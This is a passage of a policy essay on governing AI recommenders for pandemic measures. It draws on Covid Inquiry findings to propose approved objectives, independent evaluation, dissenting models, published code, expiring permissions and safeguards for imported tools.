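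AURORAI, a second project from the same EU funding call, is intended to evaluate non-pharmaceutical measures and use AI agents for decision support. Pandemic Pact's *Advancing pandemic preparedness and response through high-quality data and AI* lists about \$8 million in funding and an end date of 2030. According to the project's CORDIS entry, the tools will be explainable and citizens will help design them, but the entry doesn't specify whether citizens will have any say over the weights.

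General guidance on AI for health can help these projects, but it leaves the hardest choices to the people running them. The WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including transparency, accountability and the protection of human autonomy. A developer could accept all six and still not know how many prevented infections justify a week of lost schooling. PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool*, which the WHO's regional office for the Americas developed with the Inter-American Development Bank, is more practical. A ministry or hospital can use it to assess a project's value, risks, governance, human oversight and protection against bias before the project starts. The assessment could reveal that nobody had approved a recommender's objective, but the ministry would then need its own procedure for approving one.

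### Rules to adopt before an emergency

Public approval of the objective should come first, because everything the recommender proposes depends on it. A parliamentary committee could hold hearings on a few sets of weights, see which measures each would favour in past epidemics, and approve one as the starting point. Nobody knows what the next disease will be like, and weights that suit a virus dangerous mainly to the old may be wrong for one that kills children. The committee could therefore approve a range and let the minister move within it if she publishes the change. Hearings would also let people question proxies for what they care about. The Institute for Government found that the aim of not overwhelming the health service was clear enough to prompt decisions in March 2020, but was not a good enough proxy for saving lives.

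The people who evaluate a recommender should not work for the team that built it, but there are few such people. A member of Britain's modelling group told the Inquiry that epidemiologists from two institutions had dominated the group. Small governments have even fewer experts to choose from, a problem that Northern Ireland's chief medical officer described as having too many single points of failure. A small country could share evaluators with its neighbours or ask people from outside epidemiology. The statistics regulator's letter about the 23,000 deaths suggests that outsiders can find important errors by asking exactly what a model compared.

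An evaluator could also maintain a dissenting model, built by different people on different assumptions. SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, and Mark Woolhouse, a member of its modelling group, argued that presenting a single view steers policy in one direction. Expert groups sometimes share a mistake. The BBC reports that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave in summer 2020.

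Jonathan Van-Tam, a former deputy chief medical officer, gave the best argument against this rule. He said that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to listen to, and would then rely on one person's view instead of a conclusion that many experts had tested. Hallett largely agreed, but wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and what causes the uncertainty. A government could apply the same compromise to a recommender. When both models favour the same measure, the minister needs only one recommendation and a note that the models agree. When they favour different measures, she should see both recommendations and the assumption that explains the difference.

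Officials should write down why they accept or override a proposal. There is a good objection to this kind of rule. When the UK Government declined to make children's rights assessments compulsory, it warned that they could become "a mechanical recitation of points". A long form would probably become one, but three sentences might not if they had to name the evidence the official used besides the tool and say what would change her mind. These notes would also help the people who maintain the tool by showing them why its proposals were accepted or overridden. British advisers rarely learned what became of their work, and one said that it seemed to vanish into a "black hole". Public Health Wales does not have a complete record of the advice it gave early in the pandemic.

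Governments should publish the recommender's code, its objective and as much of its data as privacy allows. SAGE's minutes did not appear until 29 May 2020, more than two months into lockdown, and the secrecy led other scientists to set up a rival public group called Independent SAGE. The UK Government now says it will publish SAGE papers "as and when appropriate", because some disclosures could cause harm. Publication can also put people in danger. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, needed police protection for nine months, and Van-Tam's family received death threats. Such threats are a good reason to withhold some names, but a much weaker one to withhold code. Commercial confidentiality is a harder problem, because Hallett would allow an exception for it, which a supplier could claim for an entire recommender. A government can avoid this by making publication a condition of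 the contract.

Permission to use a recommender should also expire. The Inquiry proposed that emergency regulations made without prior parliamentary approval should normally lapse within two months, and the UK Government replied that the right approach would depend on the emergency. A recommender's permission might run out in the middle of a wave, but the agency could then stop the recommendations and keep producing projections for officials to use.

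An agency could end the permission sooner if the recommender fails a test of accuracy. For example, the agency could suspend it if admissions fall outside its 95% range in at least three of eight weeks, counting only weeks in which officials followed its proposals. If the ranges are accurate and each week is independent, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the ranges contain the true value only 68% of the time, as EpiWorld's did, the agency would suspend the recommender in about half of such periods. Real forecasting errors tend to come in runs, so false alarms would be more common than this calculation suggests. The test would also miss a bad objective, since a recommender can predict admissions perfectly and still propose the wrong measure.

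### When days matter

An official facing a fast epidemic may see all of this as paperwork that leads to more deaths. Jeremy Farrar, a SAGE member, told Harvard Public Health that failing to make a decision "is a decision itself". If cases double every two days, they grow about elevenfold in a week. A two-day review would let those cases double, compared with growth of about 13% in an epidemic that doubles every eleven days.

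But most of these rules take effect before the emergency. A committee can approve the objective, evaluators can test the tool, and the government can publish the code years before anyone needs them. During an outbreak, the second model can run at the same time as the first, and the minister can write three sentences of reasons in a few minutes. If even that takes too long, she could act at once and publish her reasons within two days.

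Approving a list of measures in advance might even save time. Edmunds's group was slow to study lockdowns partly because ministers had not said what they were willing to consider, and the group could have seen that from such a list. In the autumn of 2020, the advice was ready and the long delay came while ministers disagreed about whether to take it, so rules of this kind did not cause it.

If a promising recommender appeared in the middle of a pandemic and no evaluator had tested it, the rules would require officials to go some weeks without its recommendations, some of which might have been good. Waiting is probably still the right choice, because ministers could see from ordinary projections that hospitals were filling up. Meanwhile, the agency could test the new tool by running it without giving officials its recommendations.

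### Countries that import their tools

Many governments will have to use a recommender that somebody else designed for another place. Even parts of a rich country, the UK, had this problem in 2020. According to Hallett, Wales had no model of its own at first and estimated its outbreak by taking about 5% of the UK figures, which ignored any differences in the age of its population or the timing of its outbreak. Scotland also scaled down a UK-wide model. Its chief statistician considered this good enough for the first lockdown and for planning hospital capacity, but the advice became a "strong offering" only in May, when his team had a model that used Scottish data alone. In Northern Ireland, UK modelling generally lagged behind local modelling, which used newer figures.

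An imported model may therefore be adequate for a broad early warning but poor for choosing between particular measures. An imported recommender also brings an objective set elsewhere, which may not suit the country using it. For example, Nguyen and Prokopenko's rule ended with far more people distancing when the price of a healthy year was higher. A poorer country that bought a tool with a high price built in could be advised to impose restrictions that it could not afford to support, such as by replacing the income of street vendors who had to stay at home.

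International projects could help with the cost. The World Economic Forum (2026) is supporting two shared platforms, one for pandemic preparedness and one for analysing pathogens, and says they will preserve each country's control over its own data ("data sovereignty"). This control is useful, but a ministry could control every record it sends and still have no say over how the tool weighs illness against lost work. In a 2025 study described by the University of Oxford, scientists and ethicists call for open data and models and for ethics research that includes people from low- and middle-income countries. Openness would let a ministry's own experts see how the tool makes this trade-off, provided the ministry can pay such experts.

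Before relying on an imported recommender, a government should be able to change its weights and its list of measures, retrain it on local data, and keep running it if the supplier withdraws. A small country may not have the staff to do this alone. Neighbouring countries could jointly pay for a regional team to test and adapt the tool, while each parliament approved the objective the tool would use in its own country. If a supplier refuses these terms, a ministry may do better to use only the tool's projections and not its recommendations.
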